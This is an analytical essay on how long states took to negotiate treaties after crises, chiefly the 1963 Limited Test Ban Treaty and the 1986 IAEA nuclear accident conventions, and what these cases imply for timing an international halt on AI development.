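# How quickly states have negotiated treaties after a crisis, and what this implies for a halt on AI development

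## How the speed of treaty-making is measured

After a crisis, governments sometimes negotiate a treaty, a written agreement that binds states under international law, and this can take from months to many years. In July 1963 diplomats from the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the text of a ban on most nuclear weapon tests within ten days of opening talks in Moscow, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, adopted its Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, as WHO records, more than five years after COVID-19 began to spread. They left for later an annex on how countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs that result. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it, as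 Buder (2026) reports in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. A WHO notice from November 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, still gives May 2027 as the target.

Both figures depend on when counting starts. The ten-day figure excludes more than eight years of earlier efforts to ban tests, while the five-year figure includes a long period before governments agreed to negotiate.

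The same timing problem arises for an AI halt, an agreement between states to stop training or developing AI systems beyond a stated limit. Researchers and campaigners have proposed one, but governments might seriously consider it only after a serious accident or an alarming finding. The length of the talks would then matter because developers could keep building more capable systems in the meantime, and a limit that made sense when talks began might come too late by the time they ended. Something similar happened with nuclear tests. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count more than 200 American and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962, years in which the two governments were also discussing a ban. Past treaties offer a reference class for an AI halt, that is, a set of past cases used as the starting point for a forecast, but they are comparable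 only if the time each one took is measured in the same way.

### From the shock to working verification

Measurement starts at the shock, the event or finding that prompts states to seek a treaty. For *Evolution of Treaties*, Bennett (2025) interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts on arms control and concluded that governments nearly always open arms control negotiations in response to a destructive event or a disruption to the balance of security.

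Governments must then make a formal decision to negotiate, called the mandate. Its date is sometimes clear. At the International Labour Organization, which makes treaties on working conditions, the process begins when the governing body puts a subject on the agenda of the annual conference. The United Nations' *Analytical Review of the Process* (1985) explains that the UN General Assembly tends to start more tentatively, and that reports to its later sessions strengthen or weaken the project. Negotiations can also begin before the mandate, which is then "merely an episode in those negotiations".

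A government, the staff of an international organisation or an expert on a committee may write the first draft of a treaty. The draft then usually passes from a small group to a larger body in which all the likely parties are represented. Without a crisis, states move slowly through this process. The International Labour Organisation discusses each draft at two annual conferences, which takes up to 30 months. The Hague Conference on Private International Law, which drafts treaties on cross-border legal disputes, needs slightly more than four years. The United Nations found that human rights treaties took anywhere from a little over a year to a decade or more.

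Adoption is when the negotiating states formally agree on a treaty's final wording. At a conference, this takes a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting unless the states choose another rule, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. Many bodies prefer consensus, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. Consensus lengthens the bargaining, but it may save time afterwards. The United Nations observed that it seemed to lead national governments to accept outer space treaties more quickly.

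Signature comes next. A state that signs a treaty endorses the text and must refrain from acts that would defeat its purpose, but under most multilateral treaties it must also ratify, or consent in some equivalent form, before it takes on the full duties. The gap between the two steps gives governments time to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires, as the United Nations explains in its handbook on the closing clauses of treaties.

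Entry into force is the date when a treaty becomes binding on the states that have consented to it. Most multilateral treaties require a set number of states to consent first, and some also require that states of a certain category be among them. Governments can apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force, which is called provisional application. They did this in 1994 with an agreement on the deep-seabed rules of the Law of the Sea convention. A state can normally end provisional application at any time by giving notice.

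A treaty can enter into force before there is any way to detect violations. The last date to measure is therefore the day verification starts working, whether it relies on remote sensors, on-site inspectors or other means. Governments have disagreed about whether a treaty must wait for verification. In 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, proposed a test ban with no international controls, arguing that no state could hide a nuclear explosion. President Eisenhower replied that disarmament without inspection would be a "mirage". An AI halt would face the same dispute, so it makes sense to measure the time to verification separately from the time to entry into force.

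### Adding up the stages

These dates divide the whole period into four intervals:

**Total time = shock to mandate + mandate to agreed text + agreed text to entry into force + entry into force to working verification**

The date of "agreed text" is the day the treaty is adopted or, when only a few states are negotiating, the day their delegates initial the final wording. If a working means of verification already exists when the treaty enters into force, the last interval is zero.

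Treating the total time as a sum of intervals is useful because each interval depends on different people. Heads of government control the first, and a leader who sees more advantage in continuing the activity can prolong it for years, whatever the state of the text. Negotiators control the second, which grows with the number of points in dispute. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union met almost continuously in Geneva from October 1958 to January 1962 without producing a treaty, largely because they could not agree on inspections. In the wider talks that followed, the Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, while the United States eventually reduced its demand to seven.

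Parliaments and ministries largely determine the third interval. Treaties of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization often need only three to six national acceptances to enter into force. The United Nations reports that six of them did so in the organisation's first decade, after an average of six months. Three of the five it concluded between 1959 and 1973 took 20 to 30 months, although the threshold was hardly any higher. A convention on Atlantic tuna that governments concluded outside the organisation's framework took 34 months to collect seven acceptances. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which would also outlaw underground tests, was still not in force when Bennett wrote in 2025.

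The length of the fourth interval depends on equipment, staff and access. In 1958 a conference of experts in Geneva designed a system for policing a complete test ban, with 170 to 180 control posts on land and another 10 on ships. If the three powers had signed a treaty based on that plan, they would still have had to build the posts. The ban they signed in 1963 left out underground tests, and both sides considered their existing detection systems good enough for the remaining environments, so the fourth interval was zero.

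Speed in one interval is therefore poor evidence of speed in the next. Negotiators can finish a text in weeks that then waits decades for ratification, or spend years writing a treaty that enters into force within a few months.

### Where the clock starts

One common mistake is to count only the final conference. For the test ban, sources disagree even on how long that took. The U.S. Department of State gives ten days for the Moscow talks, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives 12. ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy, gives 21 because it counts up to the signing ceremony on 5 August. These differences matter little, because all three figures leave out nearly a decade of earlier deliberation, which ADST itself credits for the quick finish.

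Short final conferences are common. According to the United Nations, when coastal states met in the 1970s to adopt the Barcelona and Kuwait conventions on regional seas, they made few changes to the draft texts. Experts and officials had done most of the work at earlier meetings. The length of such a conference shows roughly how long it takes to approve a nearly finished text.

The other mistake is harder to spot. People who look back from a signed treaty for the crisis that caused it tend to pick the most recent one. For the test ban, that is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which brought the two superpowers close to nuclear war. The treaty text was ready nine months later. But the demand for a ban was much older and arose from a different shock.

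On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). Fallout gravely sickened people on nearby islands, and the authorities evacuated 236 of them. It also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and what had happened became public when the boat returned to port two weeks later. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing, and the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected a moratorium, arguing that it would give the Soviet Union a chance to catch up.

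Counting from Castle Bravo, the agreed text took more than nine years. The table sets the two clocks side by side.

| Interval | From Castle Bravo, March 1954 | From the Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to mandate | 14 months, to the first test ban proposals in a UN disarmament subcommittee (May 1955) | 7 to 8 months, to the announcement of the Moscow talks (10 June 1963) |
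| Mandate to agreed text (25 July 1963) | 8 years 2 months | 45 days |
| Agreed text to entry into force (10 October 1963) | 77 days | 77 days |
| Entry into force to working verification | None | None |
| Total | About 9 years 7 months | About 12 months |

The choice of mandate in the middle column is debatable. One could instead pick 31 October 1958, when the three powers opened a conference on the test ban alone. That would move about three and a half years from the second interval to the first and leave the total unchanged. The choice of shock matters far more, since it changes the total almost tenfold.

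Both measures have some validity, but each has flaws. The nine years include long periods when one side or the other did not much want a treaty, so they overstate the time that willing governments would need. Castle Bravo is also an imperfect starting point, because the first American and Soviet hydrogen explosions, in 1952 and 1953, had already raised alarm about fallout. The nine months have a more serious flaw as a guide to an AI halt, because by October 1962 the negotiators had already spent years arguing about exactly what a ban would cover and how to police it. Using the nine months to forecast an AI halt means assuming that comparable work has already been done.

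A list of treaties that followed crises also leaves out the crises that set negotiations back. In the spring of 1960, the test ban negotiators had narrowed their differences to the number of inspections and the length of a pause in small underground tests. Burr and Montford write that the chance of a deal at the Paris summit that May disappeared after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. Interviewees told Bennett that Washington and Moscow dropped talks on banning anti-satellite weapons as a direct result of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

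### How much text exists before the shock

Much of the difference between the two clocks depends on whether governments had a prepared text, which is a draft, a model agreement or a set of guidelines that they already had before the shock. Preparation can be divided into four levels.

The least advanced starting point for a treaty negotiation is to have no draft. Governments may share a worry, but they have no common wording and perhaps no agreed definitions. The United Nations found that most of its treaty conferences instead worked from a draft that another body had prepared, with the Third Conference on the Law of the Sea as the notable exception.

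Non-binding guidelines are one step up. The General Assembly has often adopted a declaration first and a treaty later, as it did with human rights and racial discrimination. A declaration gives the treaty's drafters principles and vocabulary that governments have already accepted, and it lets states try out the rules before committing to them. But it leaves the hardest bargaining undone, because states accept wording more easily when it doesn't bind them.

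A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets out general duties and procedures and leaves the specific limits to later agreements, usually called protocols. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is based on a framework convention of 1985. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, protocols of this kind make treaty-making simpler and faster. The UN's environment programme used a similar division for the Barcelona and Kuwait conventions and reported that it "speeded up the pace of negotiations considerably". The programme was judging its own method and had no comparison group, but the reasoning is sound enough, because the parties, the meetings and the procedure for adding rules already exist when a protocol is negotiated.

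The top level is a complete draft, with the duties, definitions and closing clauses all written out. States only have to settle a few disputed points and sign. Bennett found that much of arms control works like this, with proposals waiting for years until they become politically possible. Individual states had worked for 30 years on ways to verify a ban before the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, Bennett chose the ten treaties in the study partly for their high ratification and good compliance, so the sample cannot show how many careful drafts were never adopted.

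Preparation mainly shortens the second interval, from mandate to agreed text. It can also shorten the fourth if the draft includes a tested method of verification. It has much less effect on the first. In 1962, Britain and the United States proposed a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones, but the Soviet Union rejected it. A year later, in July 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called for a ban of the same kind.

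## The 1963 test ban after the Cuban Missile Crisis: starting from an existing draft

The United States and Britain had presented a draft of a limited test ban in Geneva ten months before Khrushchev called for one in July 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, followed quickly and entered into force 347 days after the Cuban Missile Crisis ended.

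| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since the crisis ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the crisis | 28 October 1962 | – | 0 |
| Announcement of the Moscow talks | 10 June 1963 | 225 | 225 |
| Initialling of the text | 25 July 1963 | 45 | 270 |
| Signature | 5 August 1963 | 11 | 281 |
| Entry into force | 10 October 1963 | 66 | 347 |

The State Department's *Editorial Note* and the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* both say the treaty entered into force on 10 October 1963. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, gives 11 October.

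Almost two thirds of the 347 days passed before the three governments announced the Moscow talks. They spent much of that time negotiating a different treaty.

### Two drafts on one day

The three powers' talks in Geneva had begun in 1958 under a testing moratorium, which collapsed in 1961. Early in 1962 James Goodby, an American disarmament official, concluded that a ban on all tests was probably out of reach. He told ADST that he therefore planned two treaties, one banning all tests and one exempting underground tests. That summer he and a colleague, Thomas Pickering, wrote most of the limited version. They took it through five drafts with the British before showing it to the Defense Department.

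On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain submitted both texts to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a Geneva forum of NATO, Warsaw Pact and non-aligned states, and offered the Soviet Union a choice between them.

The comprehensive draft would have banned every nuclear test and set up an international commission, with its own staff, to police the ban. Seismic stations would record tremors, and any tremor that the records could not identify as an earthquake or an explosion would be eligible for on-site inspection. The United States or Britain could choose which of these events in the Soviet Union a team would visit, up to an annual quota, and the Soviet Union would have the same right. The American negotiator, Arthur Dean, expected 50 to 75 unidentified events a year on Soviet territory.

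The drafters left blank the quota, the area that a team could search, and each country's share of the costs. They also allowed up to twelve months after entry into force for the new seismic stations to start operating. Even if Moscow had signed at once, full verification might not have begun until a year after the treaty became binding.

The limited draft was much simpler, with a preamble and six articles that fill four pages in the United Nations' *Draft treaty* (1962). It contained the same basic duty not to test, but only in the atmosphere, the space above it and the seas. It also covered any explosion elsewhere that sent radioactive debris beyond the borders of the state responsible. It did not provide for a commission, a network of stations or inspections. The main unfinished part was an annex on explosions for peaceful purposes, such as large excavations.

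Soviet delegates immediately rejected both texts. They said the West wanted inspections to find military targets, and that a limited ban would "legalize" underground testing. They would consider a limited ban only if it came with a moratorium on underground tests. The Americans and British refused, because the Soviet Union had ended the previous moratorium by resuming tests.

### The winter dispute over inspections

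After the crisis the Soviet position shifted, though at first only on the comprehensive ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both expressed hope for a test ban in the letters that settled the crisis. On 6 November the UN General Assembly voted 75 to none, with both superpowers abstaining, to call for all testing to stop by 1 January 1963. Kennedy had earlier called that date a reasonable target, but it passed without a treaty.

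In a letter to Kennedy on 19 December, Khrushchev offered two to three on-site inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations, sealed instruments that the negotiators called "black boxes". The Soviet Union had refused any inspection for more than a year, and Jacobson and Stein report that Kennedy was "exhilarated" by the letter.

| Period | American and British demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
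| Early 1962 | 12 to 20 inspections a year | No inspections |
| November 1962 to January 1963 | 8 to 10 inspections, and at first 10 automatic stations | 2 to 3 inspections and 3 automatic stations (from December) |
| February to April 1963 | 7 inspections and 7 automatic stations | 2 to 3 inspections and 3 automatic stations |

Khrushchev seems to have believed he was accepting an American figure. He claimed in his letter that Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister on 30 October that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. At about the same time, Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told a Soviet scientist that the United States could probably lower its demand if the Soviets accepted a small number. Soviet delegates later said Wiesner had mentioned two or three, and the Americans in Geneva never denied their account. By his own account,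 Khrushchev had persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to agree to three inspections on the basis of these reports. When the Americans asked for more, he felt betrayed and thought he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

Private talks began in Washington on 14 January, moved to New York and ended on 31 January. The two sides agreed that each country would run its own ordinary seismic stations, and on three sites for automatic stations in each superpower. But they could not agree on what to discuss first. Before fixing the number of inspections, the Americans wanted to know how an inspection would work: who would be on the team, how large an area it could search and how the other side would choose the event to inspect. The Soviet negotiators wanted to fix the number first and regarded the other questions as delay.

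The difference between three and seven inspections a year was small compared with the number of suspicious tremors. By Dean's estimate, seven inspections would have covered 9 to 14 percent of a year's unidentified events, and three would have covered 4 to 6 percent. Inspections were meant to deter cheating, since a violator could not know which events the other side would choose to inspect. William Foster, who headed the American disarmament agency, argued that a country would have to keep one or two inspections in reserve until December. With a quota of three, it could use only one for most of the year.

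Some officials in Washington would have accepted a lower number. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, was reportedly willing to accept six, and Wiesner thought five would give enough security. The non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had expected the Americans to ask for five.

The evidence suggests that more than two or three inspections a year stood between the governments and a treaty. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark's staff counted at most 57 senators in favour of the American proposal, ten short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even seven inspections were too few. Khrushchev had his own reason to resist. In memoirs quoted by Burr and Montford, he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Jacobson and Stein also suspect that the disagreement went beyond numbers, since the Soviet side refused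 to discuss how inspections would work.

Better instruments later narrowed the technical gap. An internal history by Foster's organisation, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968), records that by 1965 the agency estimated three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963. But by then the Soviet Union had withdrawn its offer of three, and the Joint Chiefs still objected.

### From deadlock to an invitation

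The three leaders began to resolve the deadlock by letter. On 24 April 1963 the American and British ambassadors gave Khrushchev a joint message from Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offering to send senior envoys to Moscow. Khrushchev's first reply was discouraging, but after another joint proposal he agreed on 8 June to receive the envoys. Two days later Kennedy announced the talks in a speech at American University in Washington. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

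The announced purpose was still a comprehensive ban. A committee of senior American officials confirmed that goal on 14 June, over the dissent of the Joint Chiefs, and most of Washington's preparation concerned the comprehensive text. But support for a limited ban was growing in the Senate. On 27 May Thomas Dodd, a Democrat who had attacked the administration's inspection proposals, introduced a resolution, with 34 sponsors from both parties, for a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the oceans.

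On 2 July, Khrushchev said in a speech in East Berlin that he would accept a ban in the three environments, and for the first time he did not ask for a moratorium on underground tests. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* (1963) notes that Washington gave the partial ban much more serious attention after this speech.

The mandate of 10 June was therefore for a different treaty from the one the governments concluded. If the count starts from 2 July, by which time both sides had publicly offered a limited ban, agreeing on the text took 23 days instead of 45.

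### Ten days in Moscow

Khrushchev himself chaired the first meeting, on 15 July. W. Averell Harriman led the American delegation and Lord Hailsham, the minister of science, led the British one. According to the State Department's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev said that he would not agree "even to one single inspection". Harriman and Hailsham said that they preferred a comprehensive ban but would accept a limited one as a first step. The Soviet side handed over a very short draft with no withdrawal clause, and the Western side handed over the August text.

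Jacobson and Stein write that the Western delegates gave up on a comprehensive treaty after a few days. The American telegrams, which were secret when they wrote, suggest that work on the limited text began almost immediately. At the second meeting, on 16 July, the delegations compared the two limited drafts article by article, as recorded by Harriman, in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17*. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, accepted several Western provisions on the spot:

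- the ban on underground explosions whose debris crossed a border
- the duty not to help other states carry out forbidden tests
- the rule that amendments needed the consent of all three original parties
- entry into force after ratification

Gromyko objected to two other provisions. The August draft allowed peaceful nuclear explosions in the forbidden environments if the original parties all agreed, or under the rules of the unfinished annex. Gromyko replied that the treaty already left out underground tests and that a second exception would weaken it in the eyes of the public. He also opposed the withdrawal clause, saying they had no need to dwell on how the treaty might end. Hailsham agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage, but thought it safer to define the grounds in advance. Harriman was concerned about China, which was working on a bomb, because the United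 States might want to resume testing if China began.

By the next day a drafting committee had agreed on all of Article I, which contains the ban itself, except the words referring to peaceful explosions. The American delegation had already decided to give up those words in return for a withdrawal clause. Harriman and Fisher state this plan in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*, and Washington had approved it on 16 July. At the afternoon session Gromyko asked whether the Senate might really object to a treaty without such a clause. Harriman answered that this was an understatement, according to the State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*.

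The negotiators agreed to include a withdrawal clause more easily than they agreed on its wording. On 18 July the Soviet side proposed letting a state leave in "extraordinary circumstances". The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* warned that this would let a state cancel the treaty on 90 days' notice for any reason, and that the Senate would "undoubtedly reject" it. The Americans wanted to name forbidden nuclear explosions as the only grounds for leaving, but the Soviet negotiators did not want wording that pointed so plainly at China. The Americans then suggested adding that the events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", and everyone accepted this. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that such events have endangered its supreme interests.

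The most serious threat to the timetable was Khrushchev's wish for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. On 17 July Gromyko hinted that progress on the test ban depended on it. Harriman answered that any such pact would have to protect Western access to West Berlin, which Gromyko refused to discuss. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, sent that night, Harriman predicted "some long arguments" and thought the Soviet side might hold up the test ban to apply pressure. A pact would have needed the consent of every NATO member. In the end the three delegations set the pact aside, promising in one sentence of their closing statement to consult their allies about further discussions.

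The negotiators spent the remaining days on wording, on France and on governments that one side or the other did not recognise, such as East Germany's. To solve the last problem, they let states lodge their ratifications in Washington, London or Moscow, so that no government had to accept papers from a regime it did not recognise.

Goodby remembered the final treaty as his 1962 draft with "very minor changes", which slightly understates the revisions. The negotiators removed the exception for peaceful explosions. They also wrote a short withdrawal clause to replace a procedure that could take up to 120 days and included a conference of all the parties. Because the Americans hoped to restore the exception later, the majority needed for amendments was lowered from two thirds to one half, though the three original parties kept a veto. But the central prohibition is recognisably the one from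 August 1962, and the clause on debris crossing a border survived almost word for word.

### Ratification by three governments

The treaty needed only three ratifications to enter into force, so the more than 100 other countries that signed it could not delay it. At the first Moscow meeting, Khrushchev had agreed to drop France from the list of original parties, which mattered because President de Gaulle refused to sign. China also refused, and exploded its first bomb in the atmosphere in October 1964.

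Senate approval was the slowest remaining step, and the administration had prepared for it. Senators on the Foreign Relations Committee saw the text two days before the negotiators initialled it, and a bipartisan group travelled to Moscow for the signing. Kennedy submitted the treaty on 8 August, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, 47 days later. The Soviet legislature's presidium unanimously ratified it the next day.

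Kennedy made concessions to win those votes. The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the United States adopt safeguards, and on 11 September Kennedy assured the Senate in writing that underground testing would go ahead vigorously and that the weapons laboratories would stay strong. The Atomic Energy Commission set off an underground test on the day the committee hearings opened. The treaty passed quickly partly because it left both countries free to keep developing nuclear weapons.

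### Why one draft succeeded and the other failed

The two August drafts allow an unusually clean comparison because the same governments wrote them, tabled them on the same day and offered them to the same opponent before the same crisis. Only one became a treaty, so having a text ready was not sufficient for agreement.

More work had gone into the comprehensive draft. It drew on the Geneva talks since 1958, several rounds of technical meetings and a full draft treaty from April 1961, and by March 1963 the Americans had written another version. But the August text left blanks where the governments disagreed most, above all on the number of inspections. After years of drafting, they had agreed on the language for much of the treaty but not on whether foreign inspectors could enter the Soviet Union.

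Leaving out underground tests removed the question of inspections. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris, which the wind can carry to where other countries can collect it. A well-buried explosion releases little or no debris. It mainly shakes the ground, and the Americans wanted inspectors to investigate tremors that distant instruments could not identify. Once the treaty permitted underground tests, those tremors no longer had to be identified, and each country could rely on its own equipment. The rule on debris also helped, because it prohibited the underground explosions that outsiders could most easily detect.

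Both sides chose to tolerate gaps in the detection equipment they had judged good enough. In September 1962 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States had a "very limited and unevaluated" ability to detect tests in outer space. The first satellites designed to detect them did not go up until the autumn of 1963. The United States also had only a limited ability to identify underwater tests, and without stations inside the Soviet Union it could not detect atmospheric explosions there of less than one kiloton.

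The test ban's value as a precedent for an AI halt therefore depends on which of the two drafts the halt would resemble. Negotiators agreed on a text 45 days after the announcement, but only for the draft that needed no inspectors. The other draft, for a complete ban, did not lead to an agreed text. The treaty's preamble promised further talks on a complete ban, but Jacobson and Stein found in 1966 that no serious negotiations on underground tests had followed.

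### How much the missile crisis explains

According to Jacobson and Stein, most analysts in the mid-1960s thought the crisis was an important cause of the change in Soviet policy, and perhaps the most important. Goodby saw "a lot" in the idea that the danger of nuclear war had pushed both leaders towards an agreement. Burr and Montford, working from declassified documents, also say that the crisis made both sides more interested in an agreement, but they treat it as one of several causes.

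One concern was fallout. Campaigners had spent years turning public opinion against atmospheric tests, which helps explain both the treaty's popularity and the environments it covers. Another concern was the spread of nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and China worried him most. A limited ban could do little to prevent this, since a new nuclear power could test underground, but his advisers thought it worth trying. The Soviet government feared a West German bomb.

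China also mattered to Khrushchev because the Soviet and Chinese communist parties were quarrelling openly. Moscow published its grievances on 14 July, the day before the test ban talks began. On 18 July Harriman reported that this conflict was Khrushchev's "first preoccupation". He thought Khrushchev hoped to isolate China by gathering as many signatures as possible. Harriman, a negotiator, was inferring Khrushchev's motives during the talks, but his explanation fits the timing better than the missile crisis does.

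The superpowers also had less to lose by giving up atmospheric tests than they would have had a few years earlier. In 1962 the United States had set off more than 90 test explosions and the Soviet Union about 40, and Jacobson and Stein observe that both were learning less from each new atmospheric test.

The order of events is the best evidence against treating the crisis as the main cause of the treaty. If fear of war had been enough, Khrushchev could have accepted the limited draft in November 1962, but he kept rejecting it until the late spring of 1963. The first concession after the crisis, the December offer of inspections, was part of the talks on the treaty that failed. The crisis probably made both leaders more willing to bargain, but the collapse of the inspection talks and the break with China do more to explain why they settled on the limited text that summer.

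The hotline agreement is more directly connected to the crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev had struggled to exchange messages reliably while their forces were on alert, and in December 1962 the United States proposed a direct communications link. The Soviet delegate in Geneva announced on 5 April 1963 that Moscow was ready to consider it. The two countries signed a memorandum of understanding on 20 June, 76 days later and 235 days after the crisis ended. The link limited no weapons and needed no inspectors, and only two governments had to agree. Even so, most of the 235 days passed before the Soviet Union agreed to discuss it.

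## The 1986 nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl: light duties agreed in five months

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. Governments responded by negotiating two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn others when an accident could send radioactive material over a border. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets the terms on which states lend each other experts and equipment.

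The notification convention entered into force 184 days after the accident, a little over half the time the test ban took after the end of the missile crisis.

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event | Days since the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl accident | 26 April 1986 | – | 0 |
| Mandate from the IAEA's Board of Governors | 21 May 1986 | 25 | 25 |
| Experts begin work | 21 July 1986 | 61 | 86 |
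| Experts agree on both texts | 15 August 1986 | 25 | 111 |
| Adoption and opening for signature | 26 September 1986 | 42 | 153 |
| Notification convention enters into force | 27 October 1986 | 31 | 184 |
| Assistance convention enters into force | 26 February 1987 | 122 | 306 |

Experts from 62 states settled both texts in less than four weeks, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Most of the 128 days from mandate to adoption were spent waiting for meetings to start. The experts convened two months after the mandate, and a special session of the General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a seat, opened six weeks after they finished.

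The mandate came after only 25 days, compared with 225 for the test ban. Australia proposed both agreements in early May, West Germany pressed for special sessions of the Board and the General Conference, and on 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international safety regime. Governments with reactors had reason to hurry because they hoped a treaty would restore public confidence in nuclear power. Italy's delegate told the other experts that the Italian government would find it difficult to keep developing nuclear power without public support. The two treaties offered reassurance without restricting the industry. An AI halt might also reassure the public, but it would do so by stopping developers' work.

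### Guidelines from an earlier accident

Governments had considered such treaties for two decades. Four Nordic states signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in 1963. Later in the decade the agency worked on a wider agreement but concluded that it was unattainable, according to its lawyers in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006). In 1967 it instead circulated model agreements that states could use among themselves. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, a 1987 IAEA review, notes that European states signed several bilateral agreements on notification and assistance from 1977 onwards.

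The next attempt followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core partly melted. The United States made a proposal in 1981, and with the Netherlands and Sweden it asked the IAEA to have government representatives prepare a convention. In February 1982 the Board asked a group of experts to study the options. The prevailing view was that a treaty would take time and that the agency should first produce advisory texts that negotiators might later make binding.

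Two small groups wrote those texts. Experts and observers from 22 states met for five days in April 1983 to draft the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). A group from 19 states met in May 1984 and produced the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The second set was published 15 months before the Chernobyl reactor exploded.

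After the Board's decision, IAEA staff prepared a working draft of each convention for the experts. Australia's delegate called these drafts invaluable, and Chile's noted that the final texts were more comprehensive. Much of the guidelines' wording survived:

| Subject | Guidelines | Conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Which releases to report | Those that cross or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance" | Those that cross or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State" |
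| What to tell other states about protecting the public | "Off-site protective measures taken or recommended" | "off-site protective measures taken or planned" |
| Treatment of foreign helpers | The state receiving help "should afford" them "the necessary privileges, immunities and facilities" | The state receiving help "shall afford" them "the necessary privileges, immunities and facilities" |

Changing "should" to "shall" turned advice into law, and governments only had to accept duties that were already written down. But the experts left out the 1985 guidelines' chapter on joint emergency planning, which covered shared exercises and compatible standards for protecting people on both sides of a border. Iran proposed that the notification convention at least mention "advance emergency response planning", but withdrew the proposal after the United States objected. Argentina complained that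 the draft did not reflect all of the guidelines' recommendations and wanted technical committees to continue the work.

As with the test ban, a prepared text was not enough on its own. The American delegate said that, despite the 1981 proposal and the two sets of guidelines, other countries had not been ready for such conventions until the previous few months. Chernobyl, whose fallout crossed borders, led to binding texts, whereas Three Mile Island had led to advisory ones.

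### The dispute over military accidents

Switzerland's delegate said the meeting's key political problem was whether to cover nuclear weapons. On 11 August, four days before the meeting ended, Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed requiring states to report any nuclear accident with serious effects across a border, whatever its source. Iran also submitted a version that named nuclear weapons and weapon tests.

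The United States opposed this on national security grounds. Until the day before the final session, its delegate had instructions to reject any reference to nuclear weapons, even an implicit one. The delegate also argued that weapon accidents and tests did not endanger the public enough to need detailed rules. India replied that if such accidents were as unlikely as the nuclear powers claimed, those powers would have almost nothing to report. By Australia's count, two of the five nuclear-weapon states had initially opposed the broadest coverage.

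On the last day the chairman found a compromise by adding one sentence, Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of accidents that the main duty does not cover. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States indicated that they would voluntarily report accidents with nuclear weapons. France had wanted a duty to report every accident, but it maintained that a state could withhold information if its national security was at stake. Spain, which had repeatedly threatened to stay out of the convention if its proposals failed, accepted the compromise because of these statements. The chairman then asked the nuclear powers to confirm their policies at the special session, and a later IAEA volume includes a set of declarations on such accidents.

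The mandatory part still covers military reactors, since it applies to any reactor "wherever located". But the experts removed nuclear weapons from it because a nuclear power refused to accept their inclusion, and the other governments preferred a narrower treaty to none. The test ban's negotiators left out underground explosions for much the same reason.

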